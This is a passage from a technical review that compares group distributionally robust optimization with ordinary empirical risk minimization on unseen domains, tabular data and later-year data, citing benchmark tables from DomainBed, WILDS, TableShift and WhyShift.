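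Even so, a team with eight examples of a rare group may not be able to set any aside. The features of a network trained from scratch on 800 images may also not be good enough for a new last layer to help. Group DRO can change the features as well as the last layer. It trained for far longer than DFR, which needed only a few epochs, but on datasets this small the longest run took less than two hours.

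## Does group DRO help on domains that were absent from training?

Nearly all the results so far concern groups that were present in the training data. To test group DRO on unseen domains, researchers treat each training hospital, camera or region as a group, then evaluate the trained model on a hospital, camera or region that was absent from training. Group DRO has done no better than ERM on most of these benchmarks, and clearly worse on several.

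### Why the guarantee does not cover a new domain

Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is a simple example of a new domain that is not a mixture of the training domains. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of a digit gives the right answer only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Color gives the right answer for 90% of the images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. Suppose we train on the first two domains and test on the third. These are the error rates of a model that relies on color and one that relies on shape:

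| Model | First domain | Second domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With equal amounts of data from the two training domains, ERM selects the color model, which has an average error of 15%. Group DRO also selects it, because its worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape model. The color model is guaranteed to have at most 20% error on any mixture of the two training domains. But color gives the right label for 80% to 90% of the images in every such mixture, so none resembles the third domain.

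For error rates, we can extend the bound to any distribution Q by adding a term for its distance from the mixtures:

$$R(\theta, Q) \le \max_g L_g(\theta) + d(Q)$$

Here d(Q) is the total variation distance from Q to the nearest mixture, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of examples. In Colored MNIST, this distance is 0.7, so the bound is 20% + 70% = 90%, which equals the color model's error. If a program can almost always tell a new hospital's images from the old ones, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

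A new domain can be outside the uncertainty set even if it seems to lie between the old ones. If one hospital's slides are pale and another's are dark, a mixture of the two contains pale slides and dark slides, but none of medium color.

Defining the groups differently would solve the problem in Colored MNIST. If the groups were the four combinations of color and label, the third domain would be a mixture of them. A model that relies on color would get two of the groups entirely wrong, so group DRO would choose one that relies on shape. But this requires knowing which attribute will change, and people who group images by hospital usually don't know that.

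The worst training domain may also provide little information about the new one. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training a model specifically on the worst-performing groups did not help. They suggest that the records for those groups were noisier. If so, group DRO would give the most weight to the least informative data. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) reports that wrong labels occur naturally in datasets used to test models on new domains, and that researchers often cannot use a model's losses to distinguish label errors from real differences between domains.

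### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with group DRO and seven other methods on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, with colored or rotated digits. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are mostly styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wild animal photographs from four camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over the held-out domains.

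The DomainBed study tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and hidden domain, then repeated the whole process three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Giving each method the same number of trials may slightly favor ERM, since group DRO also has a step size to set. Qiao and Low (2024) explain in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that DomainBed's ERM draws equal numbers of examples from each training domain. Both methods therefore use the domain labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of the worst-case objective better than most.

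They selected models in three ways:

1. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without one of the training domains and tests it on that domain. After doing this for each training domain, it picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all of them.
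3. Test-domain validation uses held-out examples from the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, and limited it to one check per combination of settings, without early stopping.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors over the three repetitions.

| Dataset | Training domains: ERM | Group DRO | Leave one out: ERM | Group DRO | Test domain: ERM | Group DRO |
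|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 32.2 ± 3.7 | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 61.2 ± 0.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 76.8 ± 1.0 | 77.5 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 0.3 | 77.4 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 83.1 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 0.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 67.7 ± 0.4 |
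| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 46.2 ± 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.2 | 52.7 ± 0.2 | 53.1 ± 0.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 0.2 | 32.8 ± 0.2 | 41.6 ± 0.1 | 34.0 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 68.4 |

ERM had a higher average than group DRO under all three model-selection rules, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, where group DRO was 7 to 8 points behind. One DomainNet domain may be so much harder than the others that group DRO gave it most of the weight. Without DomainNet, ERM led by 0.4 points with training-domain validation and 0.9 with leave-one-domain-out validation, while group DRO led by 0.6 with test-domain validation.

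### Why the selection rule changes the ranking

Colored MNIST accounts for most of group DRO's lead in that last comparison. When the hidden domain was the one with the reversed colors, models chosen by training-domain validation scored 10.0% with either method, as the color model would. Held-out images from the training domains have the same link between color and label as the training images, so choosing models this way favors those that rely on color. Test-domain validation favors models that rely on it less, and it raised accuracy on the reversed domain to 30.0% for ERM and 37.4% for group DRO. Group DRO had therefore produced some models that relied less on color, but identifying them required data from the test domain.

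Leave-one-domain-out validation failed on Colored MNIST for a different reason. With one domain hidden, two remain, and validation holds out one of those, so each trial model learns from a single domain. If a model trains on the domain where color predicts the label 80% of the time and is validated on the one where the relationship is reversed, it scores about 10% if it relies on color and 50% if it has learned nothing. Validation can therefore favor settings that prevent learning, which probably explains why ERM's accuracy on the first domain fell from 72.7% to 46.0%.

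As in the tests on known groups, comparing the methods under different selection rules would reverse their ranking. Group DRO with test-domain validation averages 1.4 points more than ERM with training-domain validation.

With training-domain validation, ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning explain these results, and they acknowledge that the same changes might improve other methods. But none of the eight alternatives they tested beat ERM's average by more than a point under the same selection rule.

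### WILDS

Some of the shifts in DomainBed are unlikely in practice, such as training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then testing on sketches. The ten WILDS datasets have more likely shifts, and Koh and colleagues trained both ERM and group DRO on all of them. The table gives scores in percent except for PovertyMap, with standard deviations over at least three runs. The last column gives ERM's score without the shift. Depending on the dataset, this comes from adding test-domain data to the training set, testing on familiar domains, splitting the data at random, or averaging over all groups.

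| Dataset and task | Change at test time | Measure | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 47.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumors | New hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 93.2 |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 39.8 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 22.4 ± 0.6 | 34.4 |
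| GlobalWheat, heads of wheat | New places and times | Average domain accuracy | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 2.0 | 63.3 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Different group proportions | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 92.2 |
| FMoW, land use | Later years, all regions | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 48.6 |
| PovertyMap, wealth | New countries | Worst correlation, urban or rural | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.60 |
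| Amazon, review ratings | New reviewers | Accuracy at 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 71.9 |
| Py150, code completion | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 75.4 |

(Macro F1 averages a score for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The no-shift score for GlobalWheat comes from a slightly different test set, on which ERM scored 49.6% with the shift.)

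Group DRO gained only on CivilComments, the one dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. It gained 14 points there, but the worst-case objective may not account for the full gain. Two methods that penalize differences between domains gained about 10 points on the same data, and Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to showing the network more examples from the minority domain.

On the nine datasets with new domains, group DRO never beat ERM. It clearly lost on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150, by 2 to 7 points. On the other five, ERM's lead was no more than about two standard errors, so we can treat those results as ties.

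The first five datasets in the table are scored on average performance, which group DRO does not try to maximize. But group DRO also failed to improve scores on FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, which are based on the worst region, type of area or reviewers. On FMoW, this may be because accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images came from later years. A method that gives more weight to regions with high training loss would therefore have been unlikely to favor the region that later did worst.

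Koh and colleagues chose settings and stopping points using validation data from domains that were in neither the training set nor the test set. For their baseline methods, this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. In DomainBed, validating on the training domains worked better, perhaps because DomainBed has only a few domains and they differ greatly. Most WILDS datasets have many more domains, such as 323 cameras in one and 8,421 code repositories in another.

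### Multi-Expert DRO

The best results for a worst-case objective on new domains come from 2025. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a single classifier may not suit domains that differ greatly. Their method, MEDRO, trains one set of features and a separate final layer, called an expert, for each of the m training domains. Write R_{i,j} for the loss of expert i on data from domain j. Training then solves

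$$\min_\theta \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^m R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \right\}$$

The first term trains each expert on its own domain. The second is the highest loss of any expert on any domain, weighted by the constant γ. With three training hospitals, MEDRO takes the maximum over nine losses, while group DRO takes it over three. The source of a new image is unknown, so the model normally averages the outputs of all the experts.

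Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set. It is larger because it pairs every expert with every domain, but all nine losses still come from the three training hospitals. The set contains no new kinds of images, so the objective doesn't guarantee good performance at a fourth hospital, and only experiments can show whether it helps there.

The table gives test results on three WILDS datasets, using the same measures as above. HeckmanDG, a 2023 method, corrects for how examples were selected for each domain and does not use a worst-case objective.

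| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | HeckmanDG | MEDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, no pretraining | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, pretrained on ImageNet | 84.2 ± 2.1 | – | 87.3 ± 2.4 | 87.8 ± 1.9 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 31.5 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |

On Camelyon17, MEDRO was 19 points more accurate than group DRO, but most of that difference probably comes from pretraining. MEDRO was 3.6 points more accurate than ERM with the same pretraining. That gap is larger than chance variation over ten runs would explain, but it was measured on only one test hospital. On iWildCam, MEDRO was only half a point ahead of ERM, even though its training included data augmentation that the baseline may have lacked.

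These results also do not show how MEDRO would compare with a well-tuned ERM, because Jeong and colleagues took all the baseline scores from earlier work without retuning the baselines. HeckmanDG did about as well as MEDRO on all three datasets, so a worst-case objective was not necessary for gains of this size.

A separate test of subpopulation shift on eight datasets had a better control for the extra layers. Worst-group accuracy averaged 67.4% with group DRO, 67.8% with group DRO and several final layers, and 69.5% with MEDRO, so the new objective contributed more than the extra layers did. But reweighting, a much simpler method, scored 68.7%, less than a point below MEDRO.

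### Label noise

Wrong labels may be a condition under which methods for new domains outperform ERM. Qiao and Low extend the earlier account of memorization, in which a large network prefers whichever feature leaves it with fewer examples to memorize. Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label in a fraction γ of n training examples, the relevant feature always matches it, and a fraction η of the labels are then flipped at random. A model that relies on the relevant feature must memorize nη examples. One that relies on the spurious feature must memorize

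$$n\big(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta\big)$$

With 1,000 examples, γ = 0.95 and no wrong labels, a network that uses the spurious feature must memorize 50 examples, while one that uses the relevant feature doesn't have to memorize any. With a quarter of the labels wrong, these numbers rise to 275 and 250. The relevant feature's advantage falls from 50 examples to 25, so the network is more likely to rely on the spurious feature if that feature is easier to learn.

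Qiao and Low expected group DRO to slow memorization by concentrating on the worst domain, even though it does not penalize memorization. They tested this on Colored MNIST, training on the two domains where color predicts the label well and testing on the one where that relationship is reversed. Both methods had the same DomainBed hyperparameter search, with validation data from the test domain. The table gives test accuracy in percent for different shares of wrong training labels.

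| Wrong labels | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 97.3 ± 0.1 |
| 5% | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 0.7 |
| 10% | 77.8 ± 1.9 | 84.5 ± 1.7 |
| 15% | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 74.9 ± 1.7 |
| 25% | 39.5 ± 1.2 | 48.3 ± 1.0 |

Group DRO and ERM were equally accurate when no labels were wrong, but group DRO was 12 points more accurate when 15% were wrong. With 25% wrong, ERM memorized 74.5% of the wrong labels and group DRO memorized 54.5%. When training ran four times as long, group DRO memorized them too. The experiment did not allow early stopping, and stopping ERM earlier might have achieved some of the same benefit.

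The advantage disappeared on real images with new domains. With 10% or 25% of the labels wrong, group DRO's accuracy was within 0.7 points of ERM's on PACS and VLCS. On Office-Home with 10% wrong, it was 0.9 points lower. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less time to memorize the wrong labels. They also note that spurious features in real images may be no easier to learn than the relevant ones, whereas color is much easier to learn than the shape of a digit.

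They also split the training data of each of three standard datasets into two domains, with the rare groups twice as common in the second as in the first. Group DRO received only the domain labels, so the worst group at test time was not a mixture of its training domains. With correct labels, its worst-group accuracy was 1.1 points above ERM's on Waterbirds, 0.2 on CelebA and 4.1 on CivilComments. With 10% of the labels wrong, the differences were +1.0, −3.7 and +0.4 points. Group DRO can help even when group proportions differ only slightly between domains, but wrong labels did not increase its advantage here.

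### Does the objective still matter after pretraining?

On Camelyon17, pretraining on ImageNet raised ERM's accuracy by 13 points, while ERM and group DRO differed by about 2 points without pretraining. Jeong and colleagues do not report a group DRO score with pretraining, so their results cannot show whether the choice of objective matters for a pretrained network. In DomainBed, where the networks for real images were pretrained, ERM and group DRO differed by less than 2 points on four of the five datasets with training-domain validation.

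All these networks are small by current standards. Even the 2025 experiments on WILDS used a DenseNet-121 and two ResNets, so they do not show whether the objective matters for models pretrained on billions of images or documents. A direct test would fine-tune the same large model with ERM, domain balancing and group DRO, with equal tuning for each. The researchers would also need to check the pretraining data, because if it included images from the test hospital, that hospital would not be a new domain.

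## Does robust training help on tabular data and on data from later years?

Most benchmarks with new domains use images or text. Banks, hospitals and government agencies more often make predictions from tables, with a row for each person or event and a column for each recorded fact, such as age or income. Robust training has not consistently beaten ordinary training on such data. Ordinary decision-tree models usually do better than neural networks trained with DRO, and the few results for data from later years are no more encouraging.

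### Boosted trees as a baseline

A decision tree sorts examples with a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost and LightGBM, two versions of boosting, were standard choices for tabular data in the early 2020s.

Researchers have tested DRO mostly on neural networks, partly because the usual DRO algorithms don't work with standard tree-training algorithms. Comparing a DRO network with an ERM network isolates the effect of the objective, but a bank can't choose a model from that comparison alone. An ordinary boosted-tree model might perform better on the worst-off group than either network, in which case a gain from DRO would have little practical value.

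Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) made both comparisons in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They tried more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups using two binary attributes, usually race and sex. These groups don't depend on the label, unlike those in Waterbirds.

The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy (in percent) that each method reached in any configuration. The DRO methods used the same kind of network as ERM.

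| Dataset and prediction | Records | ERM network | Group DRO | CVaR | Chi-squared DRO | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, high income | 499,350 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 79.6 |
| ACS Public Coverage, public health insurance | 341,487 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| BRFSS, diabetes | 175,745 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| LARC, student grades | 169,032 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 49.2 | 61.0 | 73.6 |
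| Adult, high income | 48,845 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 7,215 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Communities and Crime, high crime rate | 1,994 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| German Credit, credit risk | 1,000 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| Average worst-group accuracy | | 77.1 | 76.9 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 79.3 |
| Average overall accuracy | | 81.5 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 82.9 |

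Group DRO and the ERM network performed almost equally on average. Group DRO was clearly ahead only on the two smallest datasets, where the scores are least reliable. The German Credit test set has about 100 people in four groups, so one prediction can change worst-group accuracy by several points. XGBoost beat group DRO on all eight datasets, by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

Group DRO was tuned over 1,620 configurations and ERM over 405, so a shorter search cannot explain why group DRO did poorly against ERM. Tuning doesn't explain XGBoost's lead on large datasets either, because XGBoost with default settings beat the best group DRO configuration on four of the five largest. Tuning did matter on small datasets. On German Credit, for example, default XGBoost reached only 55% in the worst group.

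The methods designed for fairness were no better. One randomizes the predictions of a boosted-tree model to equalize error rates between groups, and lowered worst-group accuracy on six of the eight datasets. Another adds fairness constraints during training. It reached 84.5% on Adult, 0.8 points more than the best ordinary tree model, but did not beat the best ordinary tree model on any other dataset.

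Group DRO probably helped so little because one flexible model can be nearly optimal for both the largest and smallest demographic groups. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained XGBoost on the largest group in five of these datasets and tested it on the smallest. Its error was only slightly higher than that of the best XGBoost model for the smallest group, so the relation between inputs and label must be similar in both groups. Group DRO is most useful when lowering error on one group raises it on another, as when relying on the background helps a model classify most birds but makes it misclassify a few.

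### CVaR and unpredictable outcomes

CVaR did far worse than group DRO. Its average worst-group accuracy was 8.5 points below ERM's, possibly because it pushed predictions toward 50%, as divergence-ball training seemed to do in Hu and colleagues' experiments. This can happen when outcomes are hard to predict from the recorded facts, as they often are in tabular data.

Suppose that for any set of recorded facts, 80% of people have a low income and 20% have a high one. ERM with cross-entropy assigns "low" a probability of 80%. At α = 0.1, CVaR counts only people with high incomes. Their loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 under the ERM model, but only 0.69 under a model that always assigns 50% to each class. No other prediction has a lower CVaR, so the robust objective selects a model that does not distinguish the classes. Group DRO avoids this problem because a group's average loss includes the predictable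 cases.

Gardner and colleagues found the same conflict in their experiments, where some DRO models with low robust losses had very low accuracy. When the researchers selected chi-squared DRO and group DRO models by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly, while XGBoost was hardly affected.

Unpredictable outcomes don't fully explain the poor results. The search included values of α up to 0.6, and at 0.6 the best prediction in the example is "low" with a probability of two thirds, which gives the same decisions as ERM. CVaR-DORO, which first discards the highest losses, reached 78.8% on ACS Income, 20 points more than plain CVaR. Outliers may account for this difference, but the two methods also used different code, so the plain version may have trained badly.

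DRO also required more computation. On ACS Income, a full search of about 12,000 boosted-tree models took one day on a CPU. The search for chi-squared DRO, with about 3,250 training runs, took 58 days of GPU time.

### TableShift

All the groups in those experiments were present in training. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tests models on new domains, using 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task holds out one or more domains, such as schools, regions or types of patient, for testing. Group DRO can use the training domains as groups when a task has several, but some tasks have only one. For eight of the tasks, the table shows the drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains for the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model.

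| Prediction | What differs in the test data | Drop, percentage points | Several training domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 | Yes |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 | No |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 | No |
| Death in hospital of an intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | 6.3 | Yes |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 | Yes |
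| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 | Yes |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.4 | No |
| Unemployment | Level of education | 1.3 | Yes |

The benchmark includes only tasks on which strong tree models lost accuracy, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, giving each 100 trials per task. The robust methods included CVaR, chi-squared DRO, and group DRO with either domains or classes as groups. None consistently beat boosted trees on the new domains. On the ten tasks with several training domains, the robust methods were no more accurate on the new domains than the ordinary ones. Their accuracy tended to drop less, but only because it was lower on the familiar domains.

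A change in class proportions can produce this result. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of healthy people and 60% of sick people. If 20% of people in the training domains are sick, its accuracy there is 84%. In a new domain where half are sick, its accuracy falls to 75%, although nothing has changed within either class. Group DRO with the classes as groups might find a model that correctly classifies 75% of each class. Its accuracy would be 75% in the training domains and in the new one, so the drop would disappear, but only because accuracy in the training domains would be 9 points lower.

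Changes in class proportions did seem to matter in TableShift, where their size had a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the drop in accuracy. The size of the change and accuracy on familiar domains together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new domains. That fit covers tasks with very different levels of accuracy, so it could still miss differences of a few points between methods. Methods designed for changes in class proportions did not solve the problem, and often lowered accuracy on both familiar and new domains.

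Gardner and colleagues chose every model by its average accuracy on the training domains, which may have put DRO at a disadvantage. They also used a simple network for all the main DRO models. A few trials of robust objectives with networks designed for tabular data did not change the overall findings, but those trials were only exploratory.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation?

A model's accuracy can drop because the new data contain more of the cases on which it was already less accurate, or because the same inputs now go with different labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark to separate these causes.

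Write P for the source data on which the model was trained and Q for the target data. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on source cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its error rate on target cases with the same inputs. The method compares the two error rates on a shared distribution S, which gives an input weight in proportion to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where p and q are the densities of x in the source and target. The weight is high only if the input is common in both. The rise in error then splits into three steps:

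$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle step keeps the inputs fixed and changes their relation to the label. The other two steps change only the inputs.

For example, take an income model and two types of worker:

| Type of worker | Share of source | Share of target | Error in source | Error in target |
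|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The error rate rises 23 points, from 12% in the source to 35% in the target. The formula for S weights both types equally, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. On this even mixture, the error is 15% with the source relation and 27.5% with the target relation. Error therefore rises 3 points when the inputs change from the source to the even mixture, 12.5 points when the relation changes, and 7.5 points when the inputs change from the even mixture to the target. The changed relation accounts for 54% of the rise and the changed inputs for 46%.

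If the target also included retired people but the source did not, S would give them no weight. The method would attribute the model's errors on them to changed inputs, because there is no way to know how the model would have performed on them under the source relation.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to XGBoost in seven settings. They then trained 22 methods with 200 configurations each and measured how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy. The last column gives R², the share of variation in target accuracy that a straight line based on source accuracy explains.

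| Setting | Drop, percentage points | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
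| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The changed relation caused most of the drop in all five moves between places. The researchers created the last setting artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. In a larger set of comparisons where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half the drop 87% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.)

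Source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy in most of the settings. TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between the two, which is consistent with this result because the figure pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others in both the source and target domains, which creates a correlation even if source accuracy is little help in choosing a model for a particular shift.

DRO's results varied greatly with the configuration, and the ranking of methods changed from one setting to another. A team without target data therefore couldn't know which configuration to choose. In a 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the study to 45 methods, 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of uncertainty set.

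### Unrecorded variables

The relation between inputs and label can change because the table omits an important variable. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict income using data from 20,000 people in California, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% there to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The two places differed most among college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. When they added one variable, how well a person speaks English, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and stayed almost the same in California, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

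With this variable, the model can presumably learn about Puerto Rico from Californians who speak little English. Reweighting the original table couldn't supply this information, because the model still couldn't distinguish people with the same recorded facts. The researchers had labeled data from Puerto Rico and present the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a developer could find such a variable before using a model in a new place.

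*When Shift Happens* (2026) gives a related explanation based on hidden confounding, where an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. It uses this to explain why ERM can match or beat specialized methods on new distributions, and why models do better when they use all available variables, including those that don't cause the outcome. A variable that doesn't affect the outcome may still carry information about the unrecorded one. This could help explain why an ordinary model with more columns does better than a robust model with fewer, although the argument concerns specialized methods in general, not DRO in particular.

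### Data from later years

Group DRO did not improve on ERM when WILDS tested it on satellite images from later years. Changes over time might seem to suit DRO better than other shifts, because changed inputs caused 87% of the performance drop when Liu, Wang and colleagues compared public health insurance data from 2010 and 2017. But this is one pair of years in one dataset.

Group DRO needs separate groups, but time is continuous, so the obvious solution is to divide the training period into windows, such as years, and treat each window as a group. Narrow windows contain few examples, which makes their losses noisy, while wide windows can hide changes within them. Whatever the width, the uncertainty set contains only mixtures of past windows, so it excludes a trend that continues beyond the range of the training data.

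Group DRO may even give the most weight to the wrong year. Consider loan applicants with identical recorded facts, of whom 40% defaulted in 2010, 30% in 2012 and 20% in 2014. The model must give them all the same probability m, and training uses the squared error. In a year with default rate r, the expected error is

$$r(1-r) + (m-r)^2$$

With equal data from each year, ERM predicts the average default rate, 30%. Group DRO predicts 40%, because 2010 has the highest loss even when the model fits that year perfectly. If the rate falls to 5% in 2017, the expected error is 0.17 for group DRO and 0.11 for ERM. A model trained only on 2014 data would have an error of 0.07.

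If the rate had instead risen from 20% to 40%, group DRO would also have predicted 40%. That would match the latest year and give a better forecast than ERM if the rise continued. Group DRO gives the most weight to the year with the highest loss, which may not be the year that most resembles the future. A fair test should therefore include a model trained only on recent data, or with more weight on recent years.

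The broadest comparison over time is *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of six tasks from five datasets in areas including news and health care. Performance was much worse on later data in every task. The benchmark covers 13 approaches, including invariant learning, which looks for patterns that hold in every period, and continual learning, which updates a model as new data arrive. None was consistently more robust to changes over time than ERM. Because this conclusion is about whole families of methods, it is only indirect evidence about worst-case training.

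Some newer tabular models don't train on the user's data. TabPFN, for example, is a network pretrained on many artificial tables. It takes a new table's labeled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) applies this approach to data that change over time. Group DRO changes the training loss, so it can't be used directly when the model is only making predictions. But the user can choose which rows to supply, and could balance the groups or favor recent years. To test whether a worst-case objective improves on these simpler choices, researchers would have to use it in pretraining or fine-tuning and compare the results.

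## Do robustly trained models do better out of distribution than their ordinary accuracy predicts?

In TableShift, robustly trained models lost less accuracy on new domains than ordinary ones, but only because they were less accurate on the familiar domains. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of robustness. Accuracy on new data can also mislead, because a model that is better in general is usually better on new data too. Researchers separate robustness from general accuracy by comparing a model with ordinary models that are equally accurate on familiar data. There is little evidence on how DRO does by this standard, but it suggests no useful advantage on new domains and a large one on some datasets with known groups.

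### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to the large image networks of the time. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution (in-distribution) and on a test set from a different distribution (out-of-distribution). When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often lay close to a straight line.

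The line is straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. This replaces an accuracy with the value z that a standard normal variable stays below with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

where a and b depend on the pair of datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains. (iWildCam uses the macro F1 score instead of accuracy.)

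| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
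| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
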